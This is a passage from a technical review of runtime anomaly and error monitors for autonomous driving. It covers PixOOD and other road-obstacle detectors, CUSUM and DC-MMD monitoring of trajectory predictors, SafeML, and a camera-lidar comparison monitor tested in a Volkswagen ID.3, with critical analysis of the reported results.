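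Chan and colleagues therefore also counted regions. The best method in their 2021 comparison had an FPR95 of 0.8% on 327 images of obstacles on roads. At a threshold chosen to balance precision and detection rate, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and produced 151 false regions, about one for every two images. At 25 images a second, that would be about 12 false regions a second.

Pixel measures also give more weight to large objects. If an image shows one nearby box of 100 × 100 pixels and five distant ones of 10 × 10, a detector that finds only the nearby box still catches 95% of the anomalous pixels.

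### How PixOOD describes normal patches

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) describes a detector that learns only from normal images. It uses the vision foundation model DINOv2 without further training. DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and describes each with 1,024 numbers, so an image scaled to 1,792 × 896 pixels has 8,192 patches.

For each known class, PixOOD reduces these 1,024 numbers to two. One is a class score from a small network trained to classify patches. The other is the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 prototypes, which are typical examples of the class in DINOv2's feature space. A class needs many prototypes because its parts can look very different, like a car's wheels and windscreen.

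Training places the prototypes cₖ among the N normal patches xᵢ of a class by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ w(k, i) × [d(xᵢ, cₖ)/βₖ + log βₖ].

Here d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, and w(k, i) is the share of patch i that belongs to prototype k. Several prototypes share a patch at first, but during training the nearest one gradually gets nearly all of it. The scale βₖ lets a prototype cover a wider area where patches are sparse, while the term log βₖ stops it from growing without limit. For fixed shares, the best βₖ is the average distance between the prototype and its patches. If a prototype has hardly any patches, the training program moves it to a randomly chosen patch.

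Vojíř and colleagues tested the parts on the road areas of three data sets:

| Version | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 73.9% |
| Distance to the nearest prototype only | 81.1% |
| Both, with one average per class | 88.1% |
| Both, with 200 prototypes from a standard clustering method | 93.0% |
| Both, with 200 PixOOD prototypes | 94.1% |
| Both, with 1,000 PixOOD prototypes | 94.8% |

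### From two numbers to a decision

The two numbers form a point z. PixOOD fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the points of normal patches. It has no examples of unknown objects, so it assumes a second, very wide bell curve for them. It then calculates the ratio

r(z) = p(z | normal) / p(z | unknown).

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson showed that, among all rules that flag at most a share ε of normal patches, the one that flags the patches with the lowest values of this ratio misses the fewest anomalies. This holds only if both curves are correct, and the curve for unknown objects is a guess.

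PixOOD gives each patch a score between 0 and 1 by comparing its ratio with the ratios of normal training patches. If only 1% of normal road patches have a ratio as low as the new patch's, the new patch gets a road score of 0.99, and a threshold of 0.95 would flag it. But if the patch resembles ordinary pavement and has a pavement score of 0.40, PixOOD can use the lower score and accept it. Including the pavement raised mean AP from 90.8% to 94.8% because it reduced false flags along the edge of the road.

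A threshold of 0.95 would flag about 5% of normal patches, or 410 of the 8,192 in one image. To flag fewer than one per image on average, the threshold would have to be above 0.9998. The actual rate may be higher, because PixOOD calibrates the score on the same training patches it used to fit the prototypes, and patches from a new street will tend to lie further from those prototypes. Calibrating on held-out images, as in conformal detection, would avoid this.

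The version for road and pavement treats everything else as unknown, including houses and sky. On the Road Anomaly data set, its AP is 96.4% within the road area but 42.0% on the whole image. A "unified" version uses one pair of numbers for all classes, the highest class score and the distance to the nearest prototype of any class. Its AP is 92.7% within the road area and 84.1% on the whole image.

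### From seconds to milliseconds

The original PixOOD takes 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time. Skipping the step that enlarges the feature map reduces the processing time to 1.2 seconds but lowers mean AP from 94.8% to 92.1%.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (July 2026) starts with a smaller version of DINOv2 and images 640 pixels wide. Even then, a Jetson AGX Orin processed only about four images a second. The graphics processor had to send its results to the main processor, which scored the classes one at a time and sent the scores back.

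The team moved this scoring to the graphics processor, which works fastest with less precise numbers. Very small probabilities would round to zero there, so the new version calculates their logarithms:

log p(z) = −½ [d² + 2 log(2π) + log |Σ|].

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance of z from the average normal point, and |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix.

For use in a vehicle, the team also calculated the final scores in advance. Since each score depends on only two numbers, a grid of 200 × 200 points per class is enough, and the processor interpolates between the four nearest points. The team then compiled the whole detector with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up networks. In half precision, part of DINOv2's calculation produced useless results on the Orin until the team rewrote it.

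| Version, at 640 pixels | Desktop GPU (RTX 4060) | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 9 images a second | 4 images a second |
| Scoring on the graphics processor | 44 | 16 |
| Compiled detector | 182 | 75 |

The compiled detector is 20 times faster than the original scoring on the desktop and 18 times faster on the Orin, where it also uses 0.44 joules per image instead of 1.80. The baseline for these comparisons already has the smaller network and images, so they do not measure the gain over the original 4.7 seconds. The times exclude loading and preparing the image, and in a vehicle the detector would have to share the processor with other networks.

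### What happened to the accuracy

Moving the scoring to the graphics processor changed AP by less than 0.15% in measurements taken before compilation. On the road areas of Lost and Found, the smaller network reached an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. The study describes this as consistent with published results for the larger network. At the FPR95 threshold, an average image would contain about 5,800 falsely flagged pixels and 2,400 correctly flagged ones.

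However, the team measured this at the full width of 2,048 pixels and doesn't report road accuracy at 640 pixels, the width that gave the highest speeds. For railways, it reports accuracy at both widths. The railway test images are real scenes with artificial obstacles, and the accuracy measures cover the whole image.

| Image width | AP | FPR95 | Images a second on the Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 43.6% | 30.1% | Not given |
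| 896 pixels | 46.8% | 31.6% | 35.5 |
| 640 pixels | 39.5% | 37.4% | 75.1 |

The middle size is the better choice here, since it is more accurate than the smallest and still processes more than the team's target of 25 images a second. But catching 95% of the obstacle pixels would mean wrongly flagging almost a third of the normal ones. The railway test did not include the original PixOOD, so it is unknown how many of these errors come from using a smaller network.

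On whole images from Lost and Found, AP fell to 0.20%, compared with about 0.12% for random scores. The study attributes the drop to false alarms beside the road, which the usual test ignores. Part of the drop may come from the labels. Chan and colleagues describe Lost and Found as labelled only for obstacles and road surface, so an unusual object beside the road would count as normal. Vojíř and colleagues' unified version reached an AP of 69.4% on whole images from a relabelled part of the same data, so the drop is not inherent in the method.

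A vehicle could also keep the road version and ignore flags outside the road, but it would then need a reliable outline of the road. If the segmentation network leaves a hole in the road area it predicts where an obstacle lies, the vehicle must fill that hole before filtering, or it will discard the obstacle's flag.

### Eight detectors on AnoVox

PixOOD learns from images in which people have labelled every pixel. *AD4AD*, from April 2026, compares eight detectors, most of them from factory inspection, that need only normal images without such labels. It tests them on 1,850 images from AnoVox, a synthetic data set made with the CARLA simulator. About 15% of the images contain an anomaly.

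Each detector uses features from a pre-trained network, and the study tried up to four networks per detector. The table shows the version of each detector with the highest pixel AP, or the smaller version where two tied. An image score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. The times are for an Intel i5 computer.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Image score | Pixel AP | Memory | Time per image |
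|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Distance to adapted normal features | 0.96 | 68% | 148 MB | 195 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | Error in rebuilding features | 0.99 | 66% | 38 MB | 19 ms |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each image position | 0.96 | 46% | 13 MB | 45 ms |
| STFPM | Difference between two networks' features | 0.93 | 42% | 177 MB | 35 ms |
| FastFlow | Estimated probability of the features | 1.00 | 39% | 117 MB | 28 ms |
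| RD4AD | Error of a second network in rebuilding features | 0.94 | 17% | 156 MB | 103 ms |
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored patch | 0.99 | 9% | 184 MB | 333 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | Training with artificial anomalies | 0.61 | 3% | 143 MB | 649 ms |

Tiny-Dinomaly is almost as accurate as CFA but uses a tenth of the computing time and a quarter of the memory. The choice of pre-trained network can matter more than the choice of detector. With WideResNet, a large network common in factory inspection, PaDiM needs 3.9 GB and 24 seconds per image, and its AP drops to 28%.

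PatchCore almost always ranks images with an anomaly above normal ones, but its anomaly map rarely marks the right place. According to the study, this is because PatchCore's stored patches carry no position information. Because the maps are so poor, it is also unclear whether PatchCore reacts to the obstacle or to something else in those images.

The study does not report FPR95, so readers cannot tell what share of normal pixels would be wrongly flagged at a 95% detection rate. All the images come from one simulator, which makes normal scenes more uniform than real streets. Even in these uniform scenes, the maps were unreliable on curves, and distant objects often went undetected.

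### The leaders on real road images

In *LARAD* (July 2026), Mu, Chen and Xu compared their own detector with earlier ones. The table combines their results with those of Vojíř and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Area scored | Highest AP | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Whole image | LARAD, 96.6% | UNO, 2.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Road | MultiShiftSeg, 95.3% | OoDDINO, 0.05% |
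| Lost and Found, corrected labels | Road | NFlowJS, 89.3% | NFlowJS, 0.65% |
| Road Anomaly | Whole image | LARAD, 94.1% | LARAD, 4.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Whole image | EAM, 82.7% | UNO, 1.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Whole image | LARAD, 98.0% | LARAD, 0.04% |

Mu and colleagues list PixOOD ahead of LARAD in average precision (AP) on Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. But the PixOOD figures they use, 96.4% and 93.6%, cover only the road area, while the figures for several competitors match or come close to whole-image results. On whole images, PixOOD's unified version reaches 84.1% on Road Anomaly and 69.4% on Lost and Found, below LARAD's 94.1% and 77.8%.

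LARAD is designed to recognise objects that are unusual only because of where they are. A traffic cone looks the same at the roadside and in the lane, but is dangerous only in the lane. The team cut familiar objects out of Cityscapes images, placed them on the road and had people remove implausible results. Adding more than 6,000 of these images to the training data raised average precision on Road Anomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD processes about 14 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

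Vojíř and colleagues object to training with artificial anomalies because it assumes what the unknown objects will look like. A test on Indian roads gives some support to their approach. UNO, which learns from such anomalies, had an AP of 94.0% and an FPR95 of 1.2% on the road area when its training images also came from India, but 66.3% and 90.8% when it was trained on Cityscapes instead. With the same change, the AP of PixOOD's road version only fell from 93.1% to 92.3%, and its FPR95 rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. A high rank on a benchmark of mostly European roads is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

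### Leaves, shadows and distant boxes

The obstacle images in SegmentMeIfYouCan include dirty and snowy roads. The labels mark patches of road that merely look different as normal, so flagging a shadow counts as an error. But any object surrounded by road counts as an obstacle, whether it is a tree stump or an empty plastic bag, so a detector can score perfectly and still make a car brake for a bag or a heap of leaves. Appearance alone may not show whether the car can drive over an object. Stereo cameras or lidar could help by measuring the object's height, although a tall heap of leaves would still look like an obstacle.

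The benchmark excludes background such as mountains and water from scoring in its anomaly images, so it does not penalize LARAD and PixOOD for flagging mountains, as both sometimes do. Chan and colleagues also left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their main results.

Distant objects are hard to detect at low resolution. Suppose a camera covers an angle of 50° with 2,048 pixels. A box 30 centimetres wide fills the width of a 14-pixel patch at 47 metres. If the computer shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the box doesn't fill a patch until it is 15 metres away. Hard braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres, which leaves about 0.2 seconds to detect the box and react. A detector may notice an object that fills only part of a patch, but the surrounding road weakens the signal.

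### What the planner needs to know

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, cannot use a map of scores directly. It needs each flagged region's distance, whether it is moving and whether it is in the car's path. Neighbouring flagged pixels can be grouped into regions, but this may merge two objects that are close together. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for separating individual unknown objects, reports only moderate performance from current methods.

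On a flat road, the planner can use the lower edge of the region to estimate the object's distance. For the same camera mounted 1.3 metres above the road, an edge 57 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away. But at an image width of 640 pixels, one patch spans about 45 of the original pixels. If the edge could be anywhere from 57 to 102 pixels below the horizon, the object could be anywhere from 28 to 50 metres away. Radar or lidar can narrow this range if the object reflects enough of the signal.

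When the system flags a distant region, the car can reasonably start by slowing down gently, which gives it time to collect more images as the object appears larger. If the region stays at the same place on the road and other sensors confirm it, the planner can steer around it or brake harder. None of the road benchmarks above measures whether such a response would be safe or how often it would be unnecessary. *AD4AD* leaves the connection to the planner for future work and proposes using the map to direct a driver's attention to the flagged area, which requires a driver ready to take over.

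## Monitoring the errors of a trajectory predictor over time

The planner also needs to know where other road users will be in a few seconds. A trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, forecasts this from their recent movements and, in some versions, a map. The car can later check each forecast against what the road user did, without anyone labeling data.

Suppose the predictor forecasts where a neighbouring car will be in one, two and three seconds, and the car ends up 0.5, 1.0 and 2.1 metres from those positions. The average displacement error is then 1.2 metres. A monitor can compute this error at each time step and raise an alarm when the sequence of errors no longer looks normal.

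### Waiting for the outcome

The full error of a forecast can be calculated only after the period it covers has ended. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses 12-step forecasts on nuScenes, a set of city recordings from Boston and Singapore. The data set has two labelled frames a second, so each forecast covers six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. If another driver unexpectedly cuts in, the manoeuvre is over before the monitor can score the forecast and raise an alarm. The car can still respond to the alarm by keeping a larger distance while its forecasts remain unreliable.

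*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) detects errors sooner by checking a forecast step by step as events unfold, and ignores harmless errors. The vehicle's planner assigns each situation a cost, which rises when another car comes too close. The monitor computes this cost for many futures that the predictor considers likely, and raises a flag if the actual cost is higher than the cost of nearly all those futures. A neighbouring car that turns unexpectedly therefore triggers a flag if it turns towards the vehicle, but not if it turns away.

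Only 3.5% of the 2,568 forecast periods contained a harmful error. At its best threshold, this monitor missed 7.9% of those periods and flagged 8.4% of the harmless ones, so about 28% of its flags would have been correct. It took less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner had already computed the costs.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, detect anomalies without waiting to see where a road user goes next. An additional network receives the first half of the road user's recorded movement and predicts the second half, which the car already knows. The anomaly score is the gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the values entering the network's last layer. On recordings from new cities and in new weather, the gradient scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The loss scored only 0.51, so a change of city or weather may hardly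 affect the errors that other monitors rely on.

In a driving simulator, the gradient score distinguished the moment one second before a collision from safe driving with scores of 0.96 to 1.00, and took 3 to 4 milliseconds. But on Argoverse, another set of real recordings, unfamiliar movements often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. Engineers would have to establish whether larger or smaller gradients indicate abnormal movement before using the score.

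### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

One large error means little, because people sometimes drive unpredictably. Guo and colleagues therefore look for a lasting change with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), the technique that the VAE detector used in the simulated emergency brake. If f is the distribution of normal errors and g their distribution after a change, each new error eₜ updates the sum W:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log[g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)]).

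The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Errors that are more likely under g increase W, and errors that are more likely under f reduce it. Because W cannot fall below zero, a long normal drive does not delay a later alarm the way it can in a martingale test.

Suppose normal errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 metre, a change raises the mean to 2 metres, and the standard deviation is 1 metre throughout. The logarithm then simplifies to eₜ − 1.5. W starts at 0, and after three normal errors of 0.8, 1.9 and 0.7 metres its values are 0, 0.4 and 0. If the first four errors after the change are 2.4, 1.8, 2.9 and 2.2 metres, W rises to 0.9, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.3. A threshold of 1 gives an alarm at the second error after the change, and a threshold of 3 gives one at the fourth.

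After the change, W rises by an average of 0.5 per step, so the delay is roughly 2b steps. If the errors are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps. The table assumes two steps a second.

| Threshold b | Approximate delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 steps (3 seconds) | At least 20 steps (10 seconds) |
| 7 | 14 steps (7 seconds) | At least 1,097 steps (9 minutes) |
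| 10 | 20 steps (10 seconds) | At least 22,026 steps (3 hours) |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 10 makes the alarm three seconds later but increases the guaranteed time to a false alarm twentyfold.

Guo and colleagues plot an example from ApolloScape, a set of recordings of dense city traffic in Beijing. With a threshold of 7, the change came at step 490 and the alarm at step 504. They also compared methods at the same false-alarm frequency. CUSUM took 3 steps to detect a change when given both full distributions, and 8 when given only their means and variances. A simpler test, which compared each error with a moving average, took 15. However, the team had produced the change artificially, so they could measure g, the distribution of errors after the change, beforehand. In a real car, nobody knows in advance how the errors will look after an unexpected change.

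### Normal errors at two levels

Plain CUSUM also assumes that normal errors always come from the same distribution. Guo and Su (2025) found in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that these errors switch between a low level in simple traffic and a high level in complicated traffic. A single threshold for both levels is either too sensitive in the city or too slow on the motorway.

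The paper's monitor, Mode-Aware CUSUM, assigns each error to the more likely level and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each level. In simulated error streams that often stayed at one level for a while, it reduced the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. Without knowledge of g, it took 12.4 steps at a false-alarm rate of 0.035. By the paper's definition, that rate means a false alarm about every 29 steps, which is far too often for a car. The method may also miss a failing predictor if the larger errors resemble those in normal but complicated traffic.

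*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, March 2026) describes the switching with a hidden Markov model. At every step, the traffic is in a low-error or a high-error state that the monitor cannot observe directly. The traffic stays in that state or switches to the other with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own bell curve of prediction errors.

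The fitted probability of switching states was 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway, 0.50 at an intersection with traffic lights and 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians. A state with a switching probability of 0.15 lasts 6.7 steps on average, but one with 0.91 lasts only 1.1, which hardly fits the paper's description of a high-error state that persists for several steps. If the probability is 0.50 in both directions, the next state does not depend on the current one.

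### Comparing blocks with DC-MMD

Guo and Su's new monitor, DC-MMD, does not require g to be known. It compares blocks of recent errors with normal errors. The method comes from *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which developed it for detecting faults, for example in power systems.

DC-MMD first pairs each error with the one before it. The error sequences 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 (in metres) contain the same values equally often, but only the first has pairs of equal errors. The pairs can therefore reveal a change in how often the traffic switches between states.

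After every 50 errors, the monitor computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the pairs in that block and the pairs from normal driving. MMD uses a kernel k(x, y), which is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for very different ones:

D² = average k within the block + average k within the normal data − 2 × average k between the two.

If all the pairs are identical, D² is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. At the width of 0.8 that Guo and Su chose, the kernel k is 0.46 for two pairs one unit apart. If the block contains only copies of one of these pairs and the normal data contain only copies of the other, D² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.46 = 1.08 and D is 1.04. With this kernel, D cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), so a few extreme errors have a limited effect.

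A CUSUM then adds up the discrepancies of successive blocks:

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ).

The offset ζ, set to 0.05, allows for ordinary variation. If every block after a change has D = 0.25, each adds 0.20 to the sum, which then passes a threshold of 0.3 after two blocks, or 100 steps, and a threshold of 0.5 after three. But two unusual blocks before any change, each with D = 0.21, would raise the sum to 0.32 and cause a false alarm at the lower threshold. According to the theory, the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with it.

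Unlike the CUSUM in the metre example, MMD does not distinguish increases in error from decreases. The normal data contain both low and high errors, so a quiet road with unusually small errors can also produce a large discrepancy. An alarm might then mean only that the forecasts are better than usual.

### Results on three sets of recordings

Guo and Su tested DC-MMD on nuScenes, ApolloScape and NGSIM, which contains highway traffic from the United States. They shifted recorded positions by about half a metre on average and at most 1 metre, which raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. The table shows each monitor's score and, in brackets, the share of normal data it flags at a 95% detection rate.

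| Monitor | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error | 0.71 (62%) | 0.64 (71%) | 0.58 (78%) | 59.4 |
| Mixture of bell curves, each error separately | 0.74 (57%) | 0.69 (65%) | 0.62 (73%) | 47.6 |
| CUSUM with one bell curve | 0.82 (44%) | 0.76 (52%) | 0.69 (61%) | 41.4 |
| CUSUM with a mixture | 0.85 (41%) | 0.79 (48%) | 0.73 (56%) | 36.2 |
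| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.88 (36%) | 0.82 (43%) | 0.77 (51%) | 26.9 |
| DC-MMD | 0.93 (24%) | 0.89 (31%) | 0.84 (39%) | 17.5 |

Guo and Su report delays 15% to 35% shorter than those of the strongest earlier sequential method at a similar false-alarm frequency. DC-MMD was also less affected by occasional very large errors, which lengthened its delay by at most 18%, compared with 52% for CUSUM with one bell curve. But when the change was unknown, a version of CUSUM that assumes only a minimum increase in the errors was just as fast as DC-MMD (16.4 steps, compared with 16.7).

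The delays are hard to reconcile with the described method. A monitor that computes its score only after every 50 errors cannot have a worst-case average delay of 17.5 steps. A table in the paper mentions a sliding window, so the tested program may have updated its score at every step, but the proofs cover separate blocks. The paper also compares the delays at a mean time to false alarm of "2", without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 study's tables, it means 100 steps. At five steps a second, a common rate for NGSIM, the car would have a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

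Guo and Su's offset is also too small. They set it equal to the average normal discrepancy, but it must be larger for the sum to tend to fall in normal driving. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a still larger offset. Even counting only the noise in the live data, their formula requires an offset above √(2/(m − 1)) for blocks of m errors, which is 0.20 for a block of 50. An offset of 0.05 would need blocks of more than 800 errors. The proof therefore does not establish the exponential protection against false alarms for the tested settings.

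The monitor itself adds little computing time. Guo and Su list DC-MMD among the methods that take less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, because it processes one error at a time. An ensemble, which runs several copies of the predictor and compares their forecasts, takes more than 10 milliseconds.

The published delays also exclude the time spent waiting to see each forecast's outcome. The 2024 study used 25-step forecasts on NGSIM. At five steps a second, the wait adds 5 seconds to a detection delay of 3.5 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 236 metres in those 8.5 seconds.

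### SafeML compares inputs

SafeML compares a window of live inputs with the training data, so it does not have to wait to see whether forecasts were right. For each input feature and class, engineers store the empirical cumulative distribution, which gives the share of training samples at or below each value. In the vehicle, SafeML computes the corresponding distributions from the live window and measures how far they are from the stored ones.

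SafeML can use several distances, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between them. For training values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and live values of 3, 4, 5 and 6, these distances are 0.5 and 2. If the live values are 13 to 16 instead, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1 and the Wasserstein distance rises to 12. Because SafeML examines each feature separately, it can miss unusual combinations, as HBOS did on the motor signals.

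In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues chose the window's length with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference. For two groups whose means differ by d standard deviations, a common rule requires about 15.7/d² samples in each. This gives 63 samples for d = 0.5 and 251 for d = 0.25. The largest sample size calculated for their simulated driving data was 91. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120 samples, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. The calculation assumes that samples are independent, but neighbouring frames are not independent.

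To set the threshold, the team measured the distance between wrongly classified test samples and the training data. They used this distance as the starting threshold and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation to reduce false alarms. Engineers have to repeat this for each window length because the distances change with the number of samples.

In CARLA, a classifier had to label a simulated driver as safe, moderate or dangerous. The dangerous driver exceeded the speed limit by 30% and ignored all traffic signs. Farhad and colleagues counted a window as good if the classifier was right on at least 80% of its samples, and as bad only if every answer was wrong. Even with this easy separation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave no usable threshold for the moderate driver, though the other three distances did. For the dangerous driver, the balance between correct and false alarms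 was much worse.

The traffic-sign results were better. The network classified 99.73% of the signs correctly, which left too few errors to study, so the team removed one class from the training data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and the distances separated correct from incorrect answers completely. But most of the errors came from the missing class, and the test compared groups of correct answers with groups of incorrect ones, whereas a real window would mix them. If a sign is readable from 40 metres away, a car at 50 km/h records only about 86 frames before passing it, too few to fill a 120-frame window.

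*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML in a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a leader. SafeML compares the colours in a traffic-sign image with the training data and rejects the image if the p-value for any of the three colour channels is 0.01 or less. Because each image is tested three times, up to 3% of normal images could trigger the fallback, a simpler form of cruise control. The study does not aim for real-time performance.

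### Dangers that are too short for a window

Monitoring errors in blocks detects a change well only if the change affects much of a block. If a share s of a block comes from an abnormal situation, the MMD is s times that of a completely abnormal block, apart from random variation. Suppose a cut-in affects 5 of the 50 errors in a block, and the MMD would be 0.5 if it affected all of them. The block's MMD is then 0.05. Subtracting the offset of 0.05 leaves zero, so the sum does not rise. If snow affected all 50 errors to the same extent, the sum would rise by 0.45.

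| Danger | Typical duration | Suitable for a window of several seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow that changes how people drive | Hours | Yes, if it affects the inputs or errors enough |
| A sensor that has moved out of position | Until someone repairs it | Yes, if it affects the inputs or errors enough |
| An unfamiliar junction | 10 to 20 seconds | Perhaps, but the alarm may come near the end |
| Another car cutting in | 2 to 3 seconds | No |
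| A pedestrian stepping out between parked cars | About 1 second | No |

Shorter windows react faster but are less reliable. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested image classifiers with windows of 10 to 1,000 images. Its method scored above 0.90 with 50 images on every network tested, but its error rates were lowest with 1,000. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 1.7 seconds to record 50 images and 33 seconds to record 1,000. For DC-MMD, Guo and Su found blocks of 25 errors noisier than blocks of 50.

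For a cut-in or a pedestrian, the car needs a check at every step, such as the planning-cost monitor or a direct measurement of distance and closing speed. A window alarm is better suited to triggering a lower speed and a longer following distance until conditions improve. The car also needs a rule for ending that response. Mode-Aware CUSUM restarts its sums from zero after each alarm, so repeated alarms can indicate that the change is still present.

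## Comparing outputs and switching to a fallback in a test car

A car with two object detectors can compare their outputs immediately, whereas a monitor that checks forecasts has to wait to see whether they were right. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany used such a comparison in a Volkswagen ID.3, along with an anomaly detector for camera images. They also planned how the car should respond to each kind of flag.

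The function monitor compares the object lists of a camera network and a lidar network. The anomaly monitor looks for unfamiliar content in camera images, using methods such as autoencoders. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording.

| | Function monitor | Anomaly monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the object detectors agree | Whether the camera image resembles the training data |
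| Planned response | Ignore the detector that deviates and combine the others | Switch to rule-based lidar detection |
| Response in the trials | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

### Matching two object lists

The function monitor compares only objects inside the "Safe Zone", an area around the car that extends in the direction of travel and depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Without this limit, the monitor would raise many needless flags, because a lidar usually has a longer range and wider field of view than a camera and so detects objects that the camera cannot confirm.

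Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe the comparison in detail for an earlier version on a 1:8 model car:

1. The monitor removes all objects outside the zone from both lists.
2. If both lists are now empty, it reports that they are consistent.
3. Otherwise, it compares every lidar object with every camera object. Two objects match if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough.
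4. If an object reaches a time limit without a match, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The time limit is necessary because the two sensors deliver data at different rates.

Suppose the lidar network reports a pedestrian 12.0 metres away and 1.7 metres tall, and the camera network reports one 12.6 metres away and 1.8 metres tall. With limits of 1 metre for distance and 0.3 metres for height, the two reports match. These numbers are invented, since neither study gives its limits. The team intends to derive the limits from a hazard analysis.

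The steps imply several weaknesses. If both networks miss a pedestrian, both lists are empty and the monitor raises no flag. The time limit also delays the flag. The listed attributes do not include an object's direction, so if the camera network detects only a pedestrian on the left and the lidar network only one on the right, at the same distance, the monitor could treat them as the same person. The object lists in the ID.3 also contain positions, which would prevent this error if the monitor compares them.

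The model car stood still in all three tests. The monitor correctly ignored a wooden dummy outside the zone, flagged a dummy inside it that only the lidar camera could detect, and accepted a traffic light that both sensors could detect. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but they show little about real disagreements. The two networks were also less independent than they appear, because both were YOLO Nano networks and the distances came from the lidar camera's measurements, so an error in those could affect both lists.

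### A box with a picture of a vehicle

The ID.3 carried three lidars, four colour cameras, a depth camera and a satellite receiver on its roof. For the trials in a car park, the team used only the forward-facing sensors and the receiver, which supplied the speed and steering angle.

In the first trial, the car drove towards a box with a poster of a car on it. The camera network classified the poster as a truck. The lidar network registered a few scattered points and did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the function monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

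Stopping was the right response because the box was in the way. But a car that relied on the camera network alone might also have braked, since that network classified the box as a truck, so the trial does not show that the monitor prevented a collision. The monitor would have been more useful in a car that relied on the lidar network and ignored points without a class.

The two networks disagreed about what the object was, but the decision to brake should depend mainly on whether something solid is in the car's path. Lidar can help determine this even when the network cannot classify the object. A size check like the one suggested for SMIRK might also have revealed the camera network's error.

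### Why two detectors cannot outvote each other

Aslam and colleagues plan to combine only outputs that a majority of the detectors confirm. The ID.3 had only two detectors, so any disagreement was a tie. The monitor could detect that at least one was wrong, but not which.

A fixed rule can break the tie, but it has a drawback. Suppose each detector misses 5% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 5% of empty zones, and their errors are independent.

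| Rule | Obstacles missed | Empty zones with a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 5% | 5% |
| Brake if either of two reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Brake only if both report it | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Follow the majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A third detector reduces both kinds of error only if the detectors rarely fail together. If fog hides 2% of obstacles from all three, a majority vote misses at least 2% of obstacles. Two detectors that share a weakness can also outvote the third. With two camera networks and one lidar network, the camera networks might well have outvoted the lidar network and classified the poster as a truck.

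When the camera and lidar networks disagree, the anomaly monitor could give the car a reason to trust the lidar network more by flagging the camera image. However, the team tested the two monitors separately, so the trials do not show how often both would flag the same scene, or which response would take priority if one triggered an emergency stop and the other triggered the fallback.

### A person lying in the road

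In the second trial, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians, but none lying down. The anomaly monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the sensor data. The team then retrained the object detector with the recording and repeated the trial. This time the detector recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the anomaly monitor did not flag the scene.

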